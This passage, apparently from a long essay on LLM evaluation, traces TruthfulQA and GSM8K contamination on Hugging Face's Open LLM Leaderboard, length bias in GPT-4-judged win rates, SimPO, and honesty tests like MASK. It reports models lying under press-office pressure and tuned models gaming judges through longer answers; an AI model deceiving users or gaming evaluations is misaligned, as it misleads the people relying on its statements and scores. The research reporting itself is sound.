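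$$\text{MC2}=\frac{\sum_{\text{true}}p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})}{\sum_{\text{true}}p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})+\sum_{\text{false}}p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})}$$

Take the mirror question with four listed answers and some invented probabilities:

| Listed answer | Status | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mirror shatters | True | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| You may cut yourself | True | 0.001 | 0.001 |
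| You get seven years of bad luck | False | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Somebody in your family falls ill | False | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| **MC2 for this question** | | **25%** | **62.5%** |

Before tuning, the true answers have a combined probability of 0.005, out of 0.020 for all the listed answers. Tuning makes the two superstitions much less probable but doesn't change the probability of the true answers, so the total falls to 0.008 and the score rises from 25% to 62.5%. The model is no more likely than before to tell a user that the mirror will shatter. The lost probability has moved to replies outside the list, which could be sensible, evasive or false in some new way. The leaderboard reported the average score over all the questions.

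Preference tuning can easily produce such a change, because DPO makes rejected answers less probable relative to preferred ones. If a training pair contains the mirror question and the rejected answer mentions bad luck, the model learns the solution to that test question. A model can also learn to begin its answers with "No", which can raise its score on questions it has never seen, because many of TruthfulQA's true answers contradict a popular belief. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice test with the question hidden. The figure doesn't carry over to the leaderboard, because the tree can compare the options with one another, which a model under MC2 cannot do. It still gives an idea of how much the wording of the answers reveals about which ones are true.

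A user in the forum thread *Reasoning behind including TruthfulQA?* reported that models with high TruthfulQA scores also denied more true statements, for instance that the actress Kate Hudson had appeared in a film she was in. These were one person's informal tests, but the result is plausible because a test made of popular errors does little to penalise a model that doubts too much.

Tuning may also make a model repeat fewer myths, which is a real gain. Lin and colleagues had suggested that fine-tuning would improve truthfulness more than building larger models would. But they intended their test only for models that had not trained on its questions. Even when a model improves without such training, it may have become more accurate rather than more honest.

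### TruthfulQA questions in the preference data

TruthfulQA's questions made up about 1.3% of the requests in UltraFeedback. In late 2023, in the thread *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, natolambert told the leaderboard's maintainers that Zephyr had been trained on these questions, as had a model he and others were building at the Allen Institute for AI. He thought this "likely gives a not realistic boost in performance". The maintainers asked him for a list of affected models with sources, received none, and closed the thread for inactivity. Two of the maintainers, Clémentine Fourrier and Nathan Habib, had also worked on Zephyr.

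In December, users discussed the problem again in a longer thread, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. Nectar, the collection of GPT-4 rankings behind Starling, also contained TruthfulQA questions. A user named HDiffusion found ten models in the leaderboard's top 20 with a traceable link to one of the two datasets. Two of them, SOLAR-10.7B from the Korean company Upstage and a model tuned from it, were false alarms, because Upstage had used a copy of UltraFeedback from which the Allen Institute had removed the TruthfulQA questions. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo pointed another developer to this copy and a similar one from Argilla, either of which a team that knew about the problem could use for free.

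Most of the other models on the list had inherited the contamination. LeoScorpius-7B was trained on Nectar. Somebody merged it into trinity-v1, somebody else built go-bruins-v2.1.1 from trinity-v1, and a further merge produced GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B. The last builder was three steps away from the dataset and may never have heard of it. Builders tended to merge whatever scored highest, and test questions in the training data raise scores, so even if nobody meant to cheat, contaminated models were more likely than clean ones to be used in new merges.

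rishiraj, in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, followed one such parent, Marcoroni-7B-v3. Its developers had tuned it with DPO on data they did not describe, and a user pointed out that it scored five points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it came from. It later disappeared from Hugging Face, but by then others had used it in many merges. One line of descent ran through at least three more models to NeuralBeagle14-7B. In January 2024 MichaelKarpe wrote in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models* that every seven-billion-parameter model with a higher average than NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. Many of them descended from Turdus, which its own author described as "a less contaminated version". It was Turdus that the researchers behind *Language Models are Super Mario* merged with NeuralBeagle14-7B.

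The result, for ordinary users, was a table full of small models with strange names. In clefourrier's *Discussion thread*, where Fourrier had invited comments on scores, one user asked why so many seven-billion-parameter models were in the top 20. The user had downloaded the seventh-place model and found it failed "to follow the most basic instructions". Another wrote that a model can score well after DPO and still fail in a conversation of several turns. Fourrier called these concerns legitimate. She said that anyone looking for a good chat model should probably consult Chatbot Arena, and that her own leaderboard was for comparing releases under the same conditions and for developers who couldn't afford to run tests themselves.

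Some users liked the contaminated models. One who wrote fantasy stories with chatbots said that go-bruins-v2.1.1 was the best he had tried, better than models several times its size. Another liked its humour. A third, Phil337, agreed that it was a good small model but thought its average of 75 should have been about 66. He based this on his own questions, most of which the larger Mixtral model got right and go-bruins got wrong. The average covered six tests, so his estimate implies a total of 54 surplus points, which TruthfulQA alone could hardly account for.

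### Flags and a detection program

Habib, who posted as SaylorTwift, ran an unfinished detection program on the models users had reported and found them contaminated "on at least truthfulqa". He flagged them, and the leaderboard began to hide flagged models unless a visitor asked to see them. The leaderboard's FAQ defined flagging as a way to report models with an unfair score, including models trained on test data and unattributed copies of other models. Developers who disagreed could open a discussion to argue their case.

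Hugging Face's log of changes to the leaderboard's code contains eight separate entries called "flag model" or "flag models" after the change that hid flagged models, then a check for merges and a checkbox for them. Later entries flag merges with incorrect labels and remove flags from models whose descriptions turned out to be correct. In *flag model*, Habib edited a plain list that links each flagged model to the discussion about it.

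Users wanted the program to test every model automatically. Habib answered that this would take a lot of compute, because the test needs the model's probability for each piece of text and the leaderboard had not saved those probabilities. The staff therefore relied on reports and checked each one by hand. As a result, developers who honestly named a model's parents and datasets could get a flag, while those who published only the weights probably wouldn't. Fourrier wanted to require developers to declare the parents and datasets, but said there was no good technical way to enforce it.

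The program's results were also hard to interpret. It estimates how predictable a test's text is to the suspect model, compared with a reference model that is supposed to be clean, and reports a value between 0 and 1. According to its instructions, a value above 0.85 meant the model had very likely trained on the test. A user named Mihaiii ran it on a model tuned on MetaMath, a popular set of maths problems, and got 0.96 for GSM8K, the leaderboard's school maths test. He then ran it on Tess-XS, a model he had no reason to suspect, and got 0.80. Another user ran Tess-XS without specifying the right reference model and got 0.98. Since one setting could give an apparently clean model such a high value, 0.96 was weak evidence that the MetaMath model had trained on the test.

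### The developers' defence

MetaMath's developers had produced their problems by rewording questions from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Fourrier at first assumed that every model tuned on MetaMath was contaminated, because LMSYS had shown that training on reworded test questions also inflates scores. One of the developers, Longhui98, replied that they had used only GSM8K's training questions and had published both the data and the code that generated it. He found the accusation disheartening and suspected that the program could not tell the training questions from the test questions, since a model that has gone over the training questions twenty times will also find the test questions very predictable.

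GSM8K has about 7,500 training questions and 1,319 test questions, and its creators published the training questions for people to train on. Suppose a training question is about Anna's three boxes of twelve eggs. A model that practises on it and then solves a test question about Tom's four bags of nine apples has learned some arithmetic. If the test question is about Tom's three boxes of twelve eggs, the model has practically seen the answer. LMSYS had found a few pairs in GSM8K that were almost this similar. Fourrier did not think they were as bad as the examples LMSYS had found in MATH, and she eventually told users that they could keep training on MetaMath. If the staff later found test questions that overlapped with the training set, they would drop those questions and recalculate everyone's score. Allowing MetaMath seems right, because developers can't be blamed for using a training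 set as its creators intended.

Many of the people who made merges could also reasonably say that the contamination was accidental. Maxime Labonne, who had built NeuralBeagle14-7B and taught many others how to merge, wrote in rishiraj's thread that all of these models should get a flag, "including mine of course". He was embarrassed to have spread contaminated models and had started again from cleaner ones. But he also thought that GSM8K and TruthfulQA were bad tests, and that the current merges seemed to perform better than the clean models. A developer called fblgit objected to the flags and compared them to the Salem witch trials. He argued that a few leaked maths problems can't raise a score on ARC's science questions by two points, so the models must have improved in other ways. He thought Hugging Face should replace GSM8K and test all the models again.

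Another user put some of the blame on Hugging Face, saying it had known about the problem for a long time without acting. The threads support this. The staff had closed natolambert's report because there was no list of affected models, though they could have started one with their own Zephyr. Hugging Face now warns in its leaderboard documentation that many tests are easy to cheat on, "accidentally or not", and that merged models tend to score above their actual performance.

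The leaderboard's role differed from test to test. UltraFeedback included TruthfulQA's questions because it needed questions with known answers, and there is no sign that the ranking influenced that choice. The ranking much better explains how the contamination spread. Builders who picked parent models by average score were unknowingly selecting for contamination. Under the scoring rule at the time, 12 extra points on TruthfulQA raised a model's average by two points, which could move it up many places near the top of the ranking.

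### Two measurements of the inflation

The detection program tries to infer from a model's probabilities whether it has seen the test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, instead gave models new questions. They worked mainly at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations. Human writers there wrote more than 1,200 school maths problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. The new test is called GSM1k, and the company kept most of it private. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, says the problems went through three rounds of review and then an independent audit. Each model saw five solved examples from GSM8K before every question. If GSM1k is no harder than GSM8K, a model that does worse on GSM1k probably owes part of its GSM8K score to having seen the GSM8K questions.

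In the final version of the paper, the largest drops in accuracy were about eight percentage points. Several model families, including Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's, did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading closed models hardly dropped. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's own questions tended to drop further, which fits partial memorisation, though the correlation was only moderate. The models with the largest drops still solved many of the new problems.

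Mistral 7B was the starting point for Zephyr, neural-chat and most of the merges. Some of the inflation in those models' scores may therefore date from before any preference tuning, and the hobbyists who tuned and merged them could have done nothing about it. Eight extra points on one of the six tests add only 1.3 points to the leaderboard's average, so memorised maths problems mattered less for a well-documented model than readers of the threads might think. They could have mattered more for a merge with twenty ancestors.

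GSM1k can't detect practice on the same kind of question. A model that has worked through 400,000 school maths problems will do well on both GSM8K and GSM1k, even if it has seen neither. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt examined this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They use "training on the test task" for any training that draws on knowledge of what the tests will ask, and they don't consider it malpractice, as they do contamination. It is more like doing past papers for a month than stealing the exam paper, but a pupil who does this may well beat a cleverer one who has never seen a multiple-choice exam.

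Researchers compared more than 50 base models, which had received only their initial training, by whether they were released before November 2023 or later. At equal training compute, the newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. The researchers then tuned every model on the same practice material, using multiple-choice exam questions for MMLU and a large set of maths problems, including MetaMath's, for GSM8K. After that, the newer models no longer had a clear lead. This suggests that most of their advantage came from more training on similar material.

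The format of the questions alone affected the results. MMLU labels the options A to D and asks for a letter, while the usual versions of ARC and HellaSwag compare the probabilities of the complete answers. The newer models had no such lead on the usual versions, but it appeared when the researchers rewrote the two tests with lettered options. Because the questions were the same, the lead came from being better at picking a letter rather than from knowing more science.

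The 17 points for practice and the 8 for memorisation come from different models and methods, so they can't be compared exactly. But they suggest that a leaderboard that caught every leaked question would still have rewarded teams that trained with its tests in mind. A developer can also adapt to a test without training on anything like it. Hugging Face's evaluation team warns in *What is model evaluation about?* that using a test to choose training methods slightly biases the finished model's score on that test, as may have happened with Zephyr on MT-Bench.

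Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest giving every model the same training on a task before comparing them. This works for maths, where the training brings out an ability the model has. It would make little sense for TruthfulQA, because if every model were trained to contradict popular beliefs, the scores would show which ones had learned to do so best.

### Whether TruthfulQA measured honesty

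Lin and colleagues defined a truthful answer as one that avoids asserting anything false. They never said that TruthfulQA measures honesty, which depends on whether a model "knows" an answer that it doesn't give. They noted that this would be hard to establish, and TruthfulQA cannot be used to check it.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to doubt that models that did well on TruthfulQA also tended to be honest. If they had, the test might still have been useful. The researchers combined each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths into a single number for general capability, then checked how closely results on various safety tests followed that number across many models. Among chat models, TruthfulQA scores followed it closely. A more capable chat model could be expected to score higher whether or not anyone had worked on its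 truthfulness, so a developer could present ordinary progress as progress in safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

This reverses what Lin and colleagues found in 2021, when larger models did worse. Their models had only learned to imitate text from the web. Post-training has since taught chat models to give the answer a well-informed person would approve of, and larger models know more of those answers. The strong correlation means that, even without contamination, readers could have guessed most of what the leaderboard's TruthfulQA column showed from the columns next to it. It doesn't prove that TruthfulQA measures only capability, because the companies with the most capable models may also work hardest on truthfulness.

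*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, tries to establish what a model believes and then checks whether it lies. The test, a project of the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has more than 1,500 items, which all follow the same steps. Suppose a company has recalled a pushchair because the brakes fail. The researchers first ask the model several neutral questions about the recall, and if it gives the same answer each time, they take this to be its belief. In a separate conversation, the model has to write for the company's press office, and a customer asks whether the brakes are safe. A judge compares the model's reply with its belief. If the model consistently said that the brakes fail but tells the customer they are safe, it has lied. A separate accuracy score compares the belief with the facts.

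| The model's belief | Its statement under pressure | Honest? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail | The brakes fail | Yes | Yes |
| The brakes fail | The brakes are safe | No | Yes |
| The brakes are safe | The brakes are safe | Yes | No |

TruthfulQA can't distinguish the last two rows by the statement alone, because the statement is the same in both. In MASK, models trained with more compute had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest, and no model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Some of the remaining cases were evasions, which MASK counted as neither honest nor lies.

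A model can't improve on MASK merely by learning more facts, but one can object to the set-up. Some people would say that a model writing for a press office is playing a part, since it is following instructions, though the customer in the example would be just as misled. The method also assumes that a consistent answer to neutral questions reveals a belief, which seems reasonable for plain facts like a product recall.

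### The second leaderboard and its closure

In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all six tests and gave three reasons. First, models had reached the level of ordinary people on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, so these tests no longer separated good models. Second, some newer models showed signs of contamination, particularly on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, whose questions had got into several tuning datasets. Third, some of the tests had faults. MMLU contained wrong answers, and the GSM8K scoring program stopped reading at a colon, so wordy models lost points unfairly.

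The new tests were these:

| Test | Task |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions with ten options instead of four |
| GPQA | Science questions at doctoral level |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries and other puzzles about 1,000 words long |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest problems from school maths competitions |
| IFEval | Instructions about form, such as using a given keyword |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 tasks in logic, language and general knowledge |

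MATH succeeded GSM8K on this list, but nothing succeeded TruthfulQA. The announcement didn't explain why, and its criteria for choosing tests (good questions, reliable scoring, little contamination so far and skills that interested users) would not have ruled out a successor. There may have been no clean, well-tested replacement, since MASK came out nine months later. Hugging Face did say that it wanted some tasks that agree with human preference, and it praised MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard for matching Chatbot Arena's ranking of models. IFEval checks only whether an answer has the required form, so a model could get full marks for a false answer with the right number of paragraphs.

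Hugging Face also began letting users vote on which submitted models to run first and marking a hand-picked group of developers as the "maintainer's choice".

When Hugging Face changed all the tests and the way it averaged them, some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Challenging Human-Level Models* (2024). Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first with 43.02 points out of 100, ahead of Meta's Llama 3-70B-Instruct with 36.67. Several of the leading models, including these two, kept fairly stable positions. The shifts don't measure how inflated the old scores had been, because a model whose old scores weren't inflated would have fallen just as far if it was good at the old tasks and bad at the new ones.

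Hugging Face singled out some models that had done well on GSM8K but now scored almost nothing on the harder MATH problems. Contamination may explain some of these results, but the scoring was also flawed. MATH answers had to follow a very specific format, and chat versions of models sometimes did much worse than their base models, apparently because they wrote too much. In February 2025 Hugging Face found that its scoring program had been rejecting correct answers with unexpected formatting. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions, which raised the average MATH result by 4.66 points and moved some models by more than 200 places in the overall table. This correction moved models further than the redesign had, and it was unrelated to their training data.

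Contamination disputes continued on the new leaderboard. When a user reported meno-tiny-0.1, a small bilingual model, for contamination with MATH, the staff again waited to hear from its author before deciding. He replied that he had not used the dataset in question and that he had trained the model on many Russian and English datasets, some of which he had generated with a larger model. Model-generated data is hard to clear of contamination because neither the author nor the staff can easily tell what the larger model was trained on.

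On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw of Hugging Face announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists it among the team's archived projects, with more than 11,000 models evaluated since 2023, while Fourrier (2025), in *Panorama of LM evaluations*, put the number at 13,000. Burtenshaw wrote that the community now maintained many good leaderboards of its own, and that sharing the work was more sustainable than "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs". He didn't mention contamination. In her slides from that spring, Fourrier was more sceptical about rankings in general. She noted that tests are interesting only while they are hard, and that rankings hold "only as long as everyone plays fair".

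One developer replied to Burtenshaw that amateurs now had nowhere to compare their own models with official figures, and that the remaining leaderboards contained only big providers' carefully prepared entries. The free test runs were indeed gone, and Burtenshaw advised anyone who wanted to know which model was best to look first at Chatbot Arena. The replacement came almost a year later and worked differently. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes a system that lets the publishers of a test host its leaderboard and collect results automatically from the models' own pages.

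## 2024: win rates judged by GPT-4 become the target

Hugging Face directed people who wanted a good chat model to Arena, but votes come in too slowly for a team that wants to compare ten settings of a tuning method overnight. In 2024 such a team usually had GPT-4 judge the responses instead. Two tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, calculated a win rate from its judgments. Their developers recommended them largely because their rankings closely matched Arena's.

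### How AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard work

AlpacaEval 2 uses the same 805 requests as the first version, but it compares the candidate's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's instead of those of the much weaker text-davinci-003. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It receives the two answers to each request in random order and gives a probability that the candidate's is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model whose answers were identical to GPT-4 Turbo's would score 50%.

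*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers behind Arena built Arena-Hard from 200,000 requests that visitors had typed into the site. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English, then had a program sort the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo gave each request a point for each of seven qualities it had, such as specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. Game development and mathematical proofs scored well, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored poorly. The team dropped requests with fewer than six points and topics that averaged below five, then drew two requests from each of 250 topics. They made sure that the final 500 contained no offensive content.

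The baseline for Arena-Hard is an early version of GPT-4, and the usual judge is again GPT-4 Turbo. The judge first writes its own answer to the request. It then compares the model's answer with the baseline's on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other, so a heavy loss counts more than a narrow one. It rates each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed, which gives 1,000 judgments per model. A Bradley–Terry fit turns these into a win rate.

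Testing a model costs about $10 on AlpacaEval 2 and $20 on Arena-Hard. Li, Chiang and colleagues also checked how well the benchmarks separate good models, by counting the pairs among 20 leading models whose margins of error did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87% of the pairs, AlpacaEval 2 separated 83%, and MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, separated 23%.

### How much of the gain was length

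Researchers already knew in 2023 that GPT-4 tended to rate long answers higher. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues examined how much of the benefit of preference tuning came from length alone. They tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models with a reward model and PPO on three public datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack ranks answers from technical question-and-answer sites by users' votes. RLCD contains pairs of answers written by a language model, one of them under instructions meant to make it worse.

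| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before tuning, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after tuning | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The researchers calculated the third row by sorting answers into groups of similar length and comparing rewards within each group. On WebGPT, an answer of a given length earned almost the same reward after tuning as before. The average reward rose because the tuned model wrote answers more than twice as long, and the reward model scored long answers higher.

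In one experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. A panel of simulated judges built on OpenAI's models rated the resulting model about as highly as one trained with ordinary preference tuning. Length can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those of the model trained for length. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to be more descriptive.

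Much of the bias toward longer answers was already in the preference data. Always picking the longer answer would match the recorded preference 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. This bias was slight, but the reward models learned it more readily than anything else. Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On Stack, balancing produced a model with shorter answers that the judges preferred.

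These labels came from human raters, website users and a language model, with no leaderboard involved, so leaderboards didn't create the tendency towards long answers. But a developer watching an uncorrected win rate would have seen the score rise as answers got longer, and would have had no reason to intervene.

### The correction for length

AlpacaEval's developers did not at first correct for length, because the human raters in their data also preferred longer answers. Once the test became a public leaderboard, they found that models could exploit the judge's bias toward length in ways that would probably not have worked on people. In one experiment, Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%.

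Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the candidate's answers were as long as the baseline's. It fits the judge's past decisions with this formula:

$$P(m\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\frac{\text{len}(m)-\text{len}(b)}{s}}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{request}}\Big)$$

Here m is the candidate, b is the baseline and σ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. The model term gives the candidate's general advantage or disadvantage. The request term accounts for some requests suiting the baseline better than others. In it, γ_x is the difficulty of request x, and the ψ values describe how difficulty affects each model. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the differences in length, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for the candidate's longer answers.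 Because tanh keeps its result between −1 and 1, each further paragraph has less effect than the one before.

Suppose the model term is −0.6, the request term is 0.1 and φ is 0.9, and the candidate's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term is 0.69. The three terms add up to 0.19, which gives the candidate a predicted win rate of 55%. The correction sets the length term to zero, which leaves −0.5 and a win rate of 38%, so the candidate's slight lead came only from its longer answer. If the answer had been two standard deviations longer, the uncorrected win rate would have risen only to 59%.

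After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when Dubois and colleagues changed the instructions about length. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models when they compared the test with Arena. With so few models, the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Li, Chiang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.92 for the corrected test, but they used only 20 leading models, which are harder to rank because they are closer together.

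The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open ones that had been through preference tuning. One was Snorkel's version of Mistral 7B, which generated 16 answers to each request and submitted the best. Its answers were nearly twice as long as those of the original GPT-4. Its win rate had been 34.9% to GPT-4's 23.6%, but with the correction it was 30.0% to GPT-4's 38.1%. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that open developers had exploited the length bias. It also fits Singhal and colleagues' finding that preference tuning made answers much longer even when it wasn't aimed at any leaderboard.

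The length correction can itself be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut almost all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving only strong ones of normal length intact. The formula attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at full length, which raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how much the formula could attribute to length lowered this to 12.2% and barely affected entries that hadn't been manipulated.

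Arena-Hard did not correct for length or formatting at first. Li, Chiang and colleagues later added a correction for length and for the density of headings, bold text and lists, modelled on Arena's style control. Without the correction, asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5% to 53.5%. With the correction, the same request lowered the score slightly, from 41.7% to 39.8%.

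### SimPO and the standard set of tests

SimPO was among the most successful of many attempts in 2024 to improve on DPO. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on tuning for mathematics, calls it one of the most popular methods of its kind. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, started from a mismatch between how DPO trains a model and how the model is then used. DPO rewards an answer for having become more probable than it was under the reference model, but the finished model writes answers without using the reference model. In their experiments, the model trained with DPO gave the preferred answer the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

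SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\big)\big],\qquad a=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, a_w and a_l are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and the rejected answer, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer has to lead. The other symbols are those of the DPO loss. In the earlier example about the sky, the model being trained gave the preferred paragraph a log-probability of −40 and the rejected sentence −35. If the paragraph has 80 tokens and the sentence 25, the averages are −0.5 and −1.4. With β at 2, the rewards are −1.0 and −2.8, so the paragraph leads by 1.8. Subtracting a margin of 1 leaves 0.8, and the loss is 0.371. Without the division by length, the paragraph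 would be behind because it is longer, and training would have to raise the probability of long texts to put it ahead. When Meng and colleagues tried this version, it produced long, repetitive answers, and the corrected win rate of their Mistral model on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

They compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods, starting from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For the plain base models they used Zephyr's recipe and datasets. For the companies' own chat versions, they kept UltraFeedback's requests but had the model write five new answers to each, and a small reward model picked the best and the worst. The main tests were AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. An appendix added the six tests of the first Open LLM Leaderboard. These are some of the results for the chat version of Llama 3:

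| | Before | With DPO | With SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| Arena-Hard | 22.3% | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| GSM8K | 68.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7% | 59.0% | 60.7% |

Both methods raised the two win rates considerably but lowered the score on GSM8K's school maths problems by about 18 points. The researchers suggested several possible causes, including the training data and the format of the maths test. The rise on TruthfulQA surprised them, and they took it as a sign that SimPO might help with safety. But UltraFeedback originally contained questions from TruthfulQA, so unless they used a cleaned copy, the rise is weak evidence even of better factual accuracy.

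After the release, users complained that the tuned Llama 3 models had got worse at maths and general knowledge. Meng and colleagues went back and trained the model at several learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the weights. These scores come from a stricter set-up in which the model sees no solved examples, so they don't match the table above:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, corrected | GSM8K | MMLU |
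|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.000001 (released) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The publicly released version had the highest win rate. Compared with the setting just below it, it gained 9 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost about 20 on maths and 7 on general knowledge. The three main tests would not have shown this drop. The team also tried adding a term to the training loss that keeps up the probability of the preferred answers. OpenAI had done something similar by mixing ordinary text prediction into InstructGPT's training, which did not make labellers like its answers any less. In the team's standard tests, the added term raised GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1% but cut the corrected win rate, the score that the field used to compare methods, from 53.7% to 41.4%.

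Preference tuning does not always cause such losses. When Meng and colleagues applied SimPO to Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the corrected win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, while maths and general knowledge stayed about the same. They had relied only on automatic tests during development, so they submitted this model to Arena to see whether real users agreed. It moved from 36th to 25th place and ranked first among models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Users' votes confirmed the improvement, but 25th place is modest for a model that the judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo in 72% of comparisons at equal length.

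Other researchers used much the same tests. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several improvements to DPO, used AlpacaEval 2. *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Fan, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested a new form of instruction tuning on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and the Open LLM Leaderboard. Using a common set of tests lets researchers compare a new method with older ones, which already have published scores on them.

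The habit lasted after the models in the tests were out of date. In November 2025, Li, Yin and colleagues presented *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, a version of DPO that gives less weight to words occurring in both answers of a pair. They trained on UltraChat and UltraFeedback and reported results on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The judges were newer, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but the baseline answers still came from the old GPT-4 models. Their abstract reports a gain over DPO of up to 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. That is the gain in raw win rate for their Llama 3.1 base model, and it falls to 5.9 points after correcting for length.

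Unlike most such papers, this one includes a safety test. A classifier judged 91% of the models' answers to harmful requests to be harmless, compared with 83% for DPO. But the researchers ran this test on separate models, trained on a different dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They didn't report how the models with the high win rates respond to harmful requests. They also didn't test for over-refusal, so a model that declined every request would have scored 100%.

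Meng and colleagues wrote that SimPO "does not explicitly consider safety and honesty" and that UltraFeedback focuses mainly on helpfulness. Papers of this kind typically don't report whether the new method changes a model's refusals, honesty or calibration, and the main tests could hardly have revealed such changes. Arena-Hard's developers had removed offensive requests, and a win rate doesn't separately count justified refusals or honest "I don't know" answers.

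### SOS-Bench

Many papers on preference tuning nevertheless said in their abstracts that their methods reduced harm or made answers more accurate. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether a judge's preference is good evidence for such claims. They built SOS-Bench, short for "Substance Outweighs Style", from 19 existing tests with known correct answers. Its 152,380 items cover world knowledge, instruction following and safety, and the researchers say it is almost seven times the size of Hugging Face's second leaderboard.

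They ran it on a large collection of models that different groups had tuned from Llama 3 8B, and compared the results with Arena-Hard scores. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, they took three versions that had received only instruction tuning, each on a different dataset, and added DPO on UltraFeedback:

| Training data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
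| Tülu mix | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tülu mix, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

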